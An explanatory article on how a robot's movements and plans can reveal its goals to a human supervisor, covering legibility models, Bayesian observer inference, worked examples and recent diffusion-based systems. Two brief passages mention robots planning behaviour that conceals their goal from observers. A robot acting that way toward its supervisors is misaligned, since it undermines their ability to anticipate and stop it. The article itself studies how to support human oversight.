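# How a robot's behaviour can show a human supervisor what it plans to do

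## What a supervisor can learn by watching a robot

People who oversee robots find out what they are about to do by reading messages and by watching the robots. Two fields study what people can learn by watching: human–robot interaction, which looks at how people and robots work together, and automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions. Researchers in both want to know how well people can predict a robot's choices from its behaviour, and whether a robot can behave in ways that make this easier.

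At night, a hospital delivery robot leaves its charging dock and rolls down a corridor towards a junction. The left branch, which a cleaner has just mopped, leads to the laboratory, and the right branch leads to the pharmacy. A technician with a stop button and a view of the corridor has perhaps ten seconds to act. She is the robot's *supervisor*, a person responsible for its task who can watch it and stop, correct or redirect it. Any such act is an *intervention*. A patient watching from a chair is an *observer*, which means anyone who watches the robot and draws conclusions about it, whether or not they can intervene.

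A robot's *goal* is the end state it is working towards, such as a blood sample on the laboratory counter. Its *plan* is the sequence of actions for getting there, such as going along the corridor, turning left at the junction and going through the double doors. Its next action is only the coming step. The difference matters when the technician is deciding whether to press the button because of the wet floor. If the robot can also turn right and reach the laboratory by a back entrance, she can't decide from its goal alone. If she can see that it is about to turn right, she can leave it alone without knowing where it is going. A plan can also include branches, such as going round if the doors are shut, that a single trip never shows. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, therefore treat the behaviour a person observes as one instance of a plan.

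The technician might get her answer from an *explicit update*, a message about the robot's state, goal or plan, given in words, on a screen or by a signal such as a flashing light. Or she might get it through *implicit communication*, the information an observer takes from the robot's task actions. For example, if the robot moves to the left well before the junction, this suggests to her that it plans to turn left, even though it hasn't sent her a message.

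### Why people see goals in movement

She can learn from the drift because people find it hard to watch a movement without looking for its goal. They do this from infancy, as the psychologists Csibra and Gergely argued in *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007). The habit rests on an expectation that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available in the situation, which Gergely and Csibra call the principle of rational action in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003).

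*What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a talk Gergely gave to roboticists, describes an experiment that shows the principle in 12-month-olds. The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the block and showed two endings, one in which the small circle jumped as before and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although it was more familiar, and the experimenters interpreted the longer look as surprise. For a comparison group, the block had been behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never had a purpose. Those infants looked equally long at both endings. The circles had no faces or limbs, which gives some hope that people will interpret the movements of a box-shaped robot on wheels in the same way.

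In Gergely's account, the infants relate an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, and can infer any one of these from the other two. For example, they can infer a hidden obstacle from the action and the goal. A supervisor who sees a robot swing round a patch of floor that looks empty may likewise infer that something is lying there. She would usually be right, but if a sensor has failed, she could mistake the fault for a deliberate detour.

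The expectation may affect what people see. According to *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, people compare the actions they watch with an ideal path, and their perception shifts towards that path when they have reason to see the action as intentional. A supervisor might therefore miss a robot's intention if its only signal is a slight departure from the straight line.

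Csibra and Gergely distinguish two directions of reasoning, and most of the robotics vocabulary is based on them. Someone who sees a friend heating water and concludes that she is making coffee is reasoning from action to goal. If he then expects her to put instant coffee in the cup, he is reasoning from goal to action. If she reaches for the tea bags instead, he can change his guess to tea, tell her that he doesn't like tea, or, if he suspects that she has mistaken the box, tell her what is in it. Similarly, a supervisor whose robot does something unexpected can revise her idea of its goal, redirect it, or correct an error in its information.

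Neither direction has a unique answer. A person pouring water into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring alone does not show which. People therefore rely on assumptions, and Csibra and Gergely describe several ways of making them. One is to remember what the same action led to before, which fails when the action is new. Another is to imagine oneself in the actor's place, which fails when the actor has a very different body. A third is to ask which goal the action would achieve efficiently. This also works for non-human actors, so it matters most for robots, but it goes wrong when the observer does not know the constraints on the actor. Drawing on studies of automation, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) similarly conclude in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* that people often understand teammates by consulting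 their own thinking, and that this seldom works with machines.

### Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

*Legible behaviour* lets an observer who does not know the goal or plan infer it quickly and confidently. For example, a cook reaching for one of two jars that stand side by side might swing a hand out to the far side so that a helper can see early which jar to expect. *Predictable behaviour* matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, as when a neighbour on her way to the station takes the usual street. Both definitions follow Dragan and Srinivasa's *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), which links legibility to inferring the goal from the action and predictability to inferring the action from the goal. The hallway study *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026)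 defines legible motion in nearly the same words.

Predictable motion is easy to confuse with motion that makes the target clear, because in simple cases they coincide. If a table holds one object, a robot hand that goes straight to it does what anyone would expect and leaves no doubt about the target. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with the handwriting in a friend's diary, which people expect to be a scrawl even though that makes it hard to read. When a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one close by, the straight path is predictable, but for much of it the hand could be going to either object. A path that bends away from the red object shows the target early, but someone who already knew the target would not have expected that path.

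*Explicable behaviour* is close to the plan that the observer thinks the robot should follow, given what they believe about the robot and the task. A taxi driver who takes the route the passenger would have chosen drives explicably, but one who makes a long detour around a closed road that the passenger has not heard about does not, even if the detour is sensible. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a robot moving on a grid of squares. The robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall on the direct route, so it goes the long way round. The detour looks pointless to an observer who does not take the arm into account.

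Explicable behaviour can still be hard to predict. If two routes to the laboratory are equally short, either would make sense to the technician, and she cannot tell which the robot will take until it commits to one. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore apply a stricter test of predictability to whole plans, based on how few ways of finishing remain once the observer has seen the beginning. A plan can pass that test and still be inexplicable. The robot cannot reverse on their grid, so an observer who has watched it start the strange detour may know exactly how it must continue but not why it went that way.

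Whole tasks are harder to interpret than single movements because people differ more in what they expect. A designer can reasonably assume that people expect a robot to take a short path when it reaches for something or drives across a room, but there is much less agreement on the proper order for tidying a ward or restocking a shelf. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that expectations learned from a crowd will fit the individual watching.

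The movement a supervisor needs from the robot therefore depends on what she already knows. If the technician doesn't know the destination, legible movement helps her most. If she already knows it from the night's schedule, she needs the robot to move as she expects, and a wide swing meant to reveal its goal may only make her wonder what is wrong.

### How evidence about a goal adds up

An observer rarely passes from ignorance to certainty in one step. Bayes' rule describes how belief ought to move in between: the new probability of each goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of seeing this movement if that goal were the true one. Suppose that the technician starts with no opinion between laboratory and pharmacy, so each has probability 0.5. The robot drifts left. She would expect such a drift on eight laboratory trips in ten, and on two pharmacy trips in ten.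 Her probability for the laboratory should now be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The supervisor's conclusion should depend a good deal on how likely each destination was before she saw the drift. If only one trip in ten at that hour goes to the laboratory, the same drift raises the laboratory's probability from 0.1 to about 0.31, so the pharmacy is still more likely.

The 0.8 and 0.2 are invented for this example, but a robot's designers usually derive such figures from the expectation of efficiency. They write a *cost function*, a rule that gives each movement or plan a number, with lower numbers for more efficient ones, and assume that observers find inefficient movements improbable. A movement that would be an inefficient way to reach a goal is evidence against that goal (Schachner and Carey, 2013). The cost function and Bayes' rule together make up one kind of *observer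 model*, the robot's model of how a person draws conclusions from its actions. A planning program can use this model to search for movements that raise the probability of the true goal early, since the formula for legible motion gives higher scores to such movements.

The arithmetic divides belief only among the goals on a list. If a corrupted map is sending the robot to a stairwell that isn't on the list, the arithmetic can still give the laboratory a probability of 0.8. This weakness matters more to a supervisor than to a bystander, because a supervisor's job includes catching faults. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for such cases with an extra hypothesis, which covers behaviour that none of the observer's other ideas about the robot can explain. They give that hypothesis a starting probability of zero when they use the same framework to generate legible behaviour, but a supervisor needs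 to start it above zero.

### Why rely on behaviour rather than messages

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, hold that people who work with automated agents must be able to redirect the agents and see what they are doing and will do next. Messages are the obvious way to show this, but Klein and colleagues point out that giving signals and monitoring others take time and energy, and that these demands easily become excessive. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload among ten challenges for people who supervise automated military systems.

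Someone must also decide whether to send a message, when, and what to put in it. The usual method is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observe that in practice such alarms tend to go off too early, and so too often, or too late. In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) built a planner that weighs the benefit of each message against a penalty for sending it. In their kitchen task, where a robot pours juice while a person makes sandwiches, the penalty for a message sent straight after another is fifteen times the penalty for one sent three seconds later. They set those figures by hand, and they describe the modelling of communication costs as under-explored. Nobody seems to have a good general estimate of how much an interruption disrupts a supervisor's work.

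Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, list language differences, background noise, poor viewing angles and visual clutter as practical obstacles to text and speech. Body movement needs no extra hardware or shared language. Messages can also be false. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that spoken explanations from language models can be convincing and still fail to reflect how the robot reached its decision. A supervisor who watches a robot turn left may not know why it turned, but can see that it did.

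### Why behaviour may not be enough

For most of the robot's trip down the middle of the corridor, its movement fits the laboratory and the pharmacy equally well. The technician may not be able to tell where it is going until it turns, and by then it is on the wet floor. A line of text at the dock naming the destination would have given her the full ten seconds. Later parts of a plan are even harder to infer, because the robot's present actions may give no sign of them.

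She may also miss a movement such as a drift to the left, which is over in a moment, whereas text can stay on a screen until she looks up. Even if she is paying attention, different actions may look the same on her camera view, a case that Sreedharan and colleagues discuss at length. Human distraction also seems to change the effects of legible motion, according to the title of the 2026 hallway study.

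Watching a robot may not reveal a problem that its automation is correcting. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for the uneven lift caused by ice on a wing. The crew may notice nothing until the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late or unprepared. Until then, the aircraft's predictable behaviour helps to hide the problem. Klein and colleagues also note that airline pilots using the most automated flight-deck systems have often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next, even though they were on board.

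People also misread what they see. Mazzola and colleagues caution that a carelessly designed robot body makes misinterpretation more likely. Cohen and colleagues asked people to predict a four-legged robot's next action from short videos, and participants were right about 44% of the time from its body motion and 88% from text. A robot can also exploit how people interpret its behaviour to conceal a goal, and Sreedharan and colleagues plan such behaviour with the same models of the observer.

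The technician may be able to tell where the robot is going from an early drift to the left, without a report, if she knows the possible destinations, has a clear view and understands how the robot moves. She may still need reports if she has a dozen robots to oversee, or one whose limits she doesn't understand. This leaves open under what conditions people can anticipate a robot's choices from its behaviour alone, correctly and early enough to intervene.

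## How a movement reveals its goal: the mathematical model

To apply Bayes' rule to its own movements, a robot needs the probability of each path given each goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* how to derive these probabilities from a single cost function, and much later work on legible motion starts from their model. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full derivation and a way to generate legible paths.

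### From a cost function to a belief

The cost function, C, gives a whole path a positive number, which is low if the observer would find the path efficient. If people expect a robot's hand to go directly to an object, C can be the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, which is also lower for smooth motion. With either measure, the path with the lowest C across an empty table is a straight line.

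The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C. Any other path gets a predictability score of exp(−C), where exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The score falls towards zero as C rises.

Legibility needs the opposite inference. When the robot has gone from its start, S, to its present position, Q, Bayes' rule for each possible goal, G, is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G),

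where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(G) is the probability of the goal before the robot moved. The difficult part is P(path so far | G), the chance that a trip to G would begin in this way. Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path from S to G and ask what share of them begins like the one observed.

Some of those paths are more plausible than others, so they give each path a weight of exp(−C). A path that costs one unit more is then about 2.7 times less probable, and no path is impossible. They take this rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committal probabilities that still respect a stated preference, in this case for cheap paths. They also assume that the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Every path that starts in the observed way then has the factor exp(−C(path so far)) in common, which gives

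P(path so far | G) = exp(−C(path so far)) × W(Q to G) / W(S to G).

Here W(X to G) is the total weight of all the paths from X to G. There are infinitely many of them, so the totals are integrals, and these are hard to compute. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, an approximation that works when the cheapest path and its close neighbours carry nearly all the weight. The total is then roughly a constant times exp(−V), where V is the cost of the cheapest path alone. If V_G(X) is the lowest cost of getting from X to G, the result is

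P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The robot now needs only the most efficient route to each goal from its starting point and from its current position.

### Why the path so far drops out

The formula simplifies further. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, because the robot has already spent that effort wherever it is going. Dividing by Z therefore removes it and leaves

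P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)).

The difference V_G(S) − V_G(Q) measures the robot's progress towards G as how much the optimal remaining route has shrunk since the start. For a given start, the modelled belief depends only on the robot's current position. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point this out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, where they extend the model to robots that pass out of sight.

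A robot that drove in circles before reaching the junction would therefore produce the same modelled belief as one that drove straight there. This is partly reasonable, because circling is an equally bad way to reach the laboratory and the pharmacy. But a technician who watched the robot circle would probably suspect a fault, and the formula doesn't include that possibility.

The cost of the path so far cancels only because the model assumes the robot is equally efficient whichever goal on the list it is pursuing. The cost would no longer cancel if the list included the extra hypothesis that Sreedharan and colleagues use for behaviour nothing else can explain, and if wasteful paths were as likely as efficient ones under that hypothesis. Three units of wasted cost would then make each ordinary goal about 20 times less probable relative to the extra hypothesis.

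### An example with two goals

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), its true goal is at (3, 4), and the only other possible goal is at (−3, 4). Both goals are 5 units from the start, and the observer initially considers them equally likely. The cost is path length. Laplace's method is less accurate for path length than for squared speed, but path length makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

If the robot moves one unit straight towards its goal, it reaches (0.6, 0.8). It is now 4 units from the true goal and about 4.82 from the other, so it has made progress of 1 towards the true goal and 0.18 towards the wrong one. The belief in the true goal is

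exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0.18)) ≈ 0.69.

If it moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0), it is about 4.47 units from the true goal and 5.66 from the other. Its progress is only 0.53 towards the true goal, but −0.66 towards the wrong one, and the belief is

exp(0.53) / (exp(0.53) + exp(−0.66)) ≈ 0.77.

The sideways step makes the route to the true goal less efficient, but it lowers the efficiency of reaching the other goal much more, and the observer's belief depends on that difference. If the robot then heads straight for its goal, the whole path is about 5.47 units long, 9 per cent longer than the direct one.

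The advantage of the detour doesn't last, as the belief in the true goal along each path shows:

| Distance travelled | Straight path | Detour through (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After three units the straight path is slightly ahead, because by then it is closer to the goal. Whether the detour is worth its cost depends on how much the observer gains from knowing early. Dragan and Srinivasa build this into their legibility score, a weighted average of the belief in the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

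legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The function f(t) sets the weights. Their example is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. The last four rows of the table, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, give rough scores of 0.83 for the straight path and 0.86 for the detour. With equal weights the scores would be 0.87 and 0.89, so the detour's lead would shrink from about 0.03 to 0.02.

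These beliefs also depend on the unit of cost. Measuring the same distances in units half as large would make the first straight step two units long and raise the resulting belief from 0.69 to 0.84. The scale of C therefore reflects an assumption about how strictly the observer expects efficiency, and a careless choice will make the beliefs too confident or not confident enough. The physical size of the scene matters for the same reason. Dragan and Srinivasa note that a robot reaching for something close by has to exaggerate more, since switching to the other object would still add little cost.

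### How exaggeration emerges

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa find a legible path by starting from the predictable one, stored as a row of points. They calculate which small shift of the points would raise the legibility score fastest, make that shift, and repeat. This standard method for approaching a maximum is called gradient ascent. They also spread each shift over neighbouring points to keep the path smooth.

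In the two-goal example, moving exactly sideways, away from the wrong goal, distinguishes the goals fastest at the start, so the path begins to bulge to the right and the robot seems to exaggerate. Exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation used by Disney's artists. Here it follows from rewarding early belief in the true goal, and Dragan and Srinivasa never programmed it in.

The bulge grows when the goals are closer together, because the observer can then infer less from a straight path. If C includes a penalty for passing close to an obstacle, an observer expects the robot to keep clear of it, but the optimisation may move the path much nearer to the obstacle to make the goals easier to tell apart. A supervisor who already knew the destination might well stop a robot that did this.

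Gradient ascent may also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best available. Dragan and Srinivasa got different final paths when they started from different initial paths.

Exaggerating a movement doesn't help when the goal has others on both sides. Suppose there is a third goal at (0, 4), between the other two, and the robot is heading for it. Each goal starts with a probability of one third. A unit step straight ahead raises the belief in the middle goal to 0.39. A unit step to the right lowers it to 0.29 and raises the belief in the right-hand goal to 0.55, and a step to the left does the same for the left-hand goal. Dragan and Srinivasa find that the most legible path to a middle goal is the predictable one. If a delivery robot is heading for the middle of three doors, the technician can't expect much of an early hint from its path, however carefully the robot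 plans it.

### Why the optimisation needs a limit

With squared speed as the cost, the search for legibility may never stop. For a movement that takes one unit of time, the lowest cost from any point to a goal is half the squared distance between them. In the two-goal example the belief in the true goal then becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−6x)),

where x is how far to the right the robot is. It gets closer and closer to 1 as x grows but never reaches it, so there is always something to gain by going further right. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and this cost, the optimisation pushes the path outwards without end. (Path length is better behaved here, because the difference between the distances to the two goals can never exceed the 6 units between them.) A robot with a goal 5 units away could be sent on a tour of the building for the sake of a gain in the tenth decimal place.

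They trace the problem to the observer model. In the formula, people go on comparing the listed goals however odd the movement becomes. Real observers may decide that the robot is malfunctioning or is heading for neither goal. The remedy Dragan and Srinivasa propose is to search only among paths that satisfy

C(path) ≤ β,

where β is a limit on cost. They call the permitted set a trust region, because they trust the observer model only inside it. In the two-goal example with path length, a limit of 5.5 allows the detour through (1, 0), which costs 5.47. It rules out one through (2, 0), which costs 6.12, although that detour would give a belief of 0.91 after two units. A limit of 5 leaves only the straight path. In the computation, the path changes freely until its cost reaches β, and after that the planner makes only the changes that raise legibility without raising the cost.

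The mathematics doesn't determine the value of β, so Dragan and Srinivasa tested several values on people who watched videos. The benefit stopped growing at 40, a figure specific to their scene and cost function. They suggest that a robot could learn this limit from its user or raise it when the scene is more ambiguous. They acknowledge that the limit keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model fails but doesn't correct the model.

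C may be harder to get right than β. Observers seem to disagree about what counts as efficient, particularly for robots with complicated arms. A robot could learn each person's expectations from movements they demonstrate, though Dragan and Srinivasa describe this as an open problem for arms with many joints. People could also get used to the way the robot moves. In Dragan and Srinivasa's preliminary work, this helped with the squared-speed cost but had severe limitations with less natural costs.

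### An observer with one viewpoint

The model so far assumes that the observer knows the robot's exact position at every moment. A supervisor usually sees the robot from one side or through one camera, so she may barely notice an exaggeration that is obvious from above. If she watches the two-goal example at table level from far off to the left, one goal is behind the other, and a sideways step by the robot hardly changes what she sees.

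Nikolaidis and colleagues deal with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees, then applying the same formulas to the projected path. When the camera is slightly above the table, the more distant of two bottles appears higher in the image. A robot arm reaching for that bottle should therefore exaggerate its movement upwards instead of sideways. In their example, the upward path has the same actual cost as the sideways one but is less legible to someone who can see everything.

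The model also allows for objects that hide the robot. While the robot is out of sight, the observer knows where it disappeared and how long ago, and the model spreads probability over the places it could have reached. Changes to the hidden part of the path cannot affect what the observer believes, so with a fixed limit on how inefficient the whole path can be, the best plan is to exaggerate the movement where the observer can see it and go more or less straight behind the obstacle.

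The projection improved people's guesses in a test with a simulated arm, but they were still poor. Participants identified the goal correctly 44% of the time when the path suited their viewpoint, and 20% when it assumed an observer who could see everything. If they had only two bottles to choose between, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that from some angles the arm's movement alone may not make the goal clear, and suggest adding head and torso movements. They also mention the reverse calculation, which would find the clearest viewpoint for a given movement. Someone deciding where to mount a supervisor's camera could use the result even if the robot's movements were fixed.

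### Choosing one step at a time

Planning a whole path in advance is no use if a person keeps altering it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, work on robot arms that a user with a motor impairment steers by joystick while the robot infers which object the user wants and helps to reach it. The user needs to know which object the robot has inferred. Their robot shows this through its movement, and it scores each possible step separately:

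step score = log P(step | inferred goal) − log P(step | most confusable other goal).

The probabilities describe how a nearly rational user would move towards each goal, making progress without wasting effort. Liu and colleagues add an explicit parameter for how close to rational the user is, whereas in the original model this depends on the scale of C. With the parameter set to 1, the straight step in the two-goal example scores 0.82 and the sideways step 1.18, the same differences in progress as before.

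The robot then multiplies the step score by a weight, λ, subtracts the distance that would remain to the inferred goal, and takes the step with the highest total. With λ = 1, the straight step has a slightly higher total than the sideways one, but with λ = 5 the sideways step has the higher total. Since the robot considers only directions within a cone around the direct one, it can't wander off indefinitely.

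On a real robot arm with two boxes 8 cm apart, the legible version took 12% longer than ordinary assistance. Liu and colleagues leave open how well it would work with many candidate goals. They also did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, though they warn that its assertive movement could make the mistake harder for a user to ignore. That might be an advantage for a supervisor with a stop button.

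### Movements learned from examples

Dragan and Srinivasa's method requires computing the most efficient route to every goal from every point along the path, which is hard for an arm with many joints in a cluttered space. Several recent systems avoid this calculation by learning from examples with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise. To produce a movement, the model starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until the result resembles the movements it was trained on. Designers can steer the movement by giving the network extra inputs, such as the goal. A diffusion policy is a diffusion model whose output is a sequence of robot actions.

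Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, train such a policy on human demonstrations that reach each goal in various ways. At every noise-removal step, they run the network once for the true goal and once for an opposing goal, then strengthen the first result and subtract part of the second. (Their printed formula has the true goal in both places, apparently by mistake.) This pushes the robot towards demonstrated movements that would be unusual if it were heading for the opposing goal. They weaken the push as the movement goes on. When they kept it strong throughout, the robot strayed into situations the demonstrations did not cover and failed more often.

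The system models the observer as a classifier trained on the same demonstrations, judging each short stretch of movement. This could suit a colleague who has watched the robot for months, but it seems less apt for a visitor. Bronars and colleagues did not test the system on people. They measured legibility in their reaching task by adding up the squared distances from the opposing goal, giving early moments more weight. A robot could always improve its score by moving further from that goal, just as in the runaway optimisation. Here the training examples provide much of the limit that the trust region provided, because the policy mostly reproduces movements it has seen. That limit depends on what the demonstrators happened to do, which may differ from what an observer would accept.

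*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a system that lets a designer choose how legible a robot's path should be. Shi, Grislain and colleagues generate varied curved paths, score each one, and rank the scores on a scale from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model then learns to generate a path with the requested score, and another turns that path into robot actions. A request for 0 is supposed to give the most predictable path, but the scale ranks paths by legibility alone, so the ranking doesn't guarantee that the middle path is the most efficient.

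Shi and colleagues' observer model uses only the robot's position, and treats positions closer to a goal as more probable for that goal. In the two-goal example, this gives the same kind of formula as squared speed, with belief depending only on x. The two models differ when one goal is nearer to the start. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the belief before any movement equals the prior, because the robot has made no progress towards either goal. Shi and colleagues' formula has no term for the starting point, so it gives the nearer goal a higher probability before the robot has moved. They tested the system only in simulation, without human observers. An operator could also use the same scale to ask for movements that hide the goal, which Shi and colleagues suggest could be useful against an adversary.

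In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) try to make a robot exaggerate its movements only where needed, since exaggeration is wasted when the goal is already obvious. They train a general diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations, freeze it, and add two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot calculates an ellipse that covers the space between itself and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the legible network steers the movement. Otherwise, the efficient one does.

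In simulated reaching among ambiguous goals, this raised the score for keeping away from the other goal from 0.52 to 0.70, but lowered the efficiency score from 0.67 to 0.43. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' reproduction of *Legibility Diffuser* kept further away, scoring 0.89, but its efficiency was 0.13. When the goals were easy to tell apart, the new system's efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the general policy. The researchers have also run the new system on a real arm, but do not yet know whether people understand its movements better. They expect that it will rarely produce a path more legible than those in its training data.

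None of these three systems learns from what people actually guessed, and all need a list of possible goals. They also assume that the observer sees the robot's position exactly, an assumption Nikolaidis and colleagues set out to remove. For example, if two cupboards stand well apart on the floor plan but line up on the technician's camera, a robot using the ellipse would class the scene as clear and take the efficient path, and she would not be able to tell which cupboard it was heading for.

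## From single movements to whole plans: formal models

A technician can tell from a robot's path that it is heading for a storeroom without knowing what it will do there. Suppose the robot is either restocking, which means leaving one box at shelf A and another at shelf B, or clearing, which means collecting expired stock from shelf A and taking it to the waste bin. To work out which task it is doing, or the order of its remaining stops, she has to use its choice of stops as evidence, as well as the shape of its path.

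Planning programs describe such tasks with actions and facts, such as that the robot is holding a box or that the bin is full. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can carry it out) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan for a goal is any sequence of actions that meets the preconditions of each action and ends with the goal's facts true. An observer who expects the robot to be efficient will expect the plan with the lowest total cost, much as she would expect a straight path across an empty floor.

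The most efficient plan is harder to recognise than a straight path. A robot with ten independent errands can do them in more than 3.6 million orders, many of which may be almost equally efficient, and no supervisor will compare them all. Yet Chakraborti and colleagues point out that nearly all the models assume an observer who plans perfectly. They mention models of people who think only a limited number of steps ahead as a possible alternative.

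### What the observer knows and has to find out

Chakraborti and colleagues sort the formal models by what the observer already knows. In models of legibility, which some researchers call transparency, the observer has a list of possible goals, and the planner looks for actions that fit as few of them as possible. A first stop at shelf B is legible in this sense, because clearing doesn't involve that shelf. In models of predictability, the observer knows the goal and has to guess the remaining steps. In models of explicability, the observer also knows the goal, but what matters is how well the plan matches her expectations.

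*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) distinguishes a robot's goal from its remaining steps, using the example of a household robot that picks up a knife. Someone cooking with the robot needs to infer what the knife is for, such as slicing vegetables, and in what order the robot will cut them. The paper's method chooses the first few actions so that an observer can predict the rest. If the observer has to predict the plan before seeing any actions, the best plan is the most efficient one. If the observer will see one action first, the robot may do better to start with a less efficient action that leaves only one efficient way to finish. For example, a robot that has to visit three shelves in a row might start at one end, because a supervisor who saw it start in the middle couldn't tell which end it would visit next.

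An observer may predict a robot's actions correctly and still be wrong about its goal. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a robot could achieve the expected goal along the way while doing something else. A technician who correctly predicts three stops in a row has good evidence about the stops, but weaker evidence about their purpose.

### Scoring a plan against expectations

To darken a bright room, a robot could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), use this example to show that the cheapest plan for a robot may be one that people find baffling. The explicability score gives such a plan a low number. In its simplest form it is

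E(π) = −min D(π, π′),

where π is the robot's plan, π′ is any plan that the observer expects, and D is the distance between the two. The minimum picks out the nearest expected plan. A plan that the observer expects therefore scores 0, and every other plan scores less. Sreedharan and colleagues, who give a slightly more general version, have the robot choose the highest-scoring plan among those it can actually carry out.

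The score depends heavily on the choice of D. Suppose restocking has a cost of 10 units if the robot visits shelf A first and 12 if it visits B first, and the technician expects it to visit A first. If D is the difference in cost, the plan that starts with B scores −2. If D counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, the same plan scores 0, because both orders contain the same two deliveries. A robot using the second measure would change the order freely, however odd that looked to the technician. Comparing the state of the storeroom after each step would reveal the change.

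Designers also need to know which plans people expect, but they usually don't. Some researchers ask people to label each of a robot's actions with the task it seems to serve, then train a program to favour plans that people can label. Chakraborti and colleagues object that this may not measure what people expect. A person might work out that the robot is at the window to darken the room without having expected it to stand there.

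### Choosing actions that reveal the goal

A planner that looks for revealing actions has to track how each action would change the observer's beliefs as well as the world. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that stacks lettered blocks to spell either BASH or HABS. Its goal is BASH. The efficient first step for both words is to move the H onto the table, so an observer would learn nothing from it. The robot picks up the S instead, because doing so at that point would fit an efficient plan only for BASH, and goes on to build ASH on top of the B. It will have to take that tower apart to free the B, but by then the observer should know the word.

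The robot scores a sequence of actions by how close the observer's beliefs are, on average, to certainty about the true goal. It takes the first action of the best sequence it finds and then plans again. It repeats this until the true goal's probability exceeds that of every other goal by at least 1/n, where n is the number of goals. With two goals, the true goal's probability must reach 0.75. An ordinary planner could then complete the task.

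MacNally and colleagues compared their transparent planner with an ordinary one in nine kinds of task, using three simulated observers. With the two observers that judged goals by cost, the transparent planner needed on average between 37% and 85% as many actions as the ordinary one to convey its goal. The third observer looked for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. With that observer, the transparent planner ranged from slightly quicker than the ordinary one to nearly twice as slow. It had used a cost-based observer model throughout, and its detours delayed the landmarks. A robot with the wrong observer model may therefore be harder to understand than one with an ordinary planner.

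No people took part in these tests. MacNally and colleagues suggest that human observers might respond differently if they knew the robot was trying to communicate. A technician who knew this might take an odd first step as a hint rather than a mistake.

Their test tasks also assume that the outcome of every action is certain. In *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, Miura and Zilberstein plan legible behaviour for actions with uncertain outcomes and balance legibility against the reward for doing the task. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, they describe the most general form of the problem as hard to solve and propose a simpler one.

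### When the observer sees only part of what happens

A supervisor with a sensor log or a poor camera feed may know only that the robot has picked something up. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, model this by letting several actions produce the same observation. After each observation, the observer updates its set of all the states consistent with what it has observed. For example, a robot may be building a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a surface and legs, and the observer learns only what kind of part the robot is holding. If the robot starts with the legs, it could be building either, but if it starts with the seat or the back, it must be building the chair.

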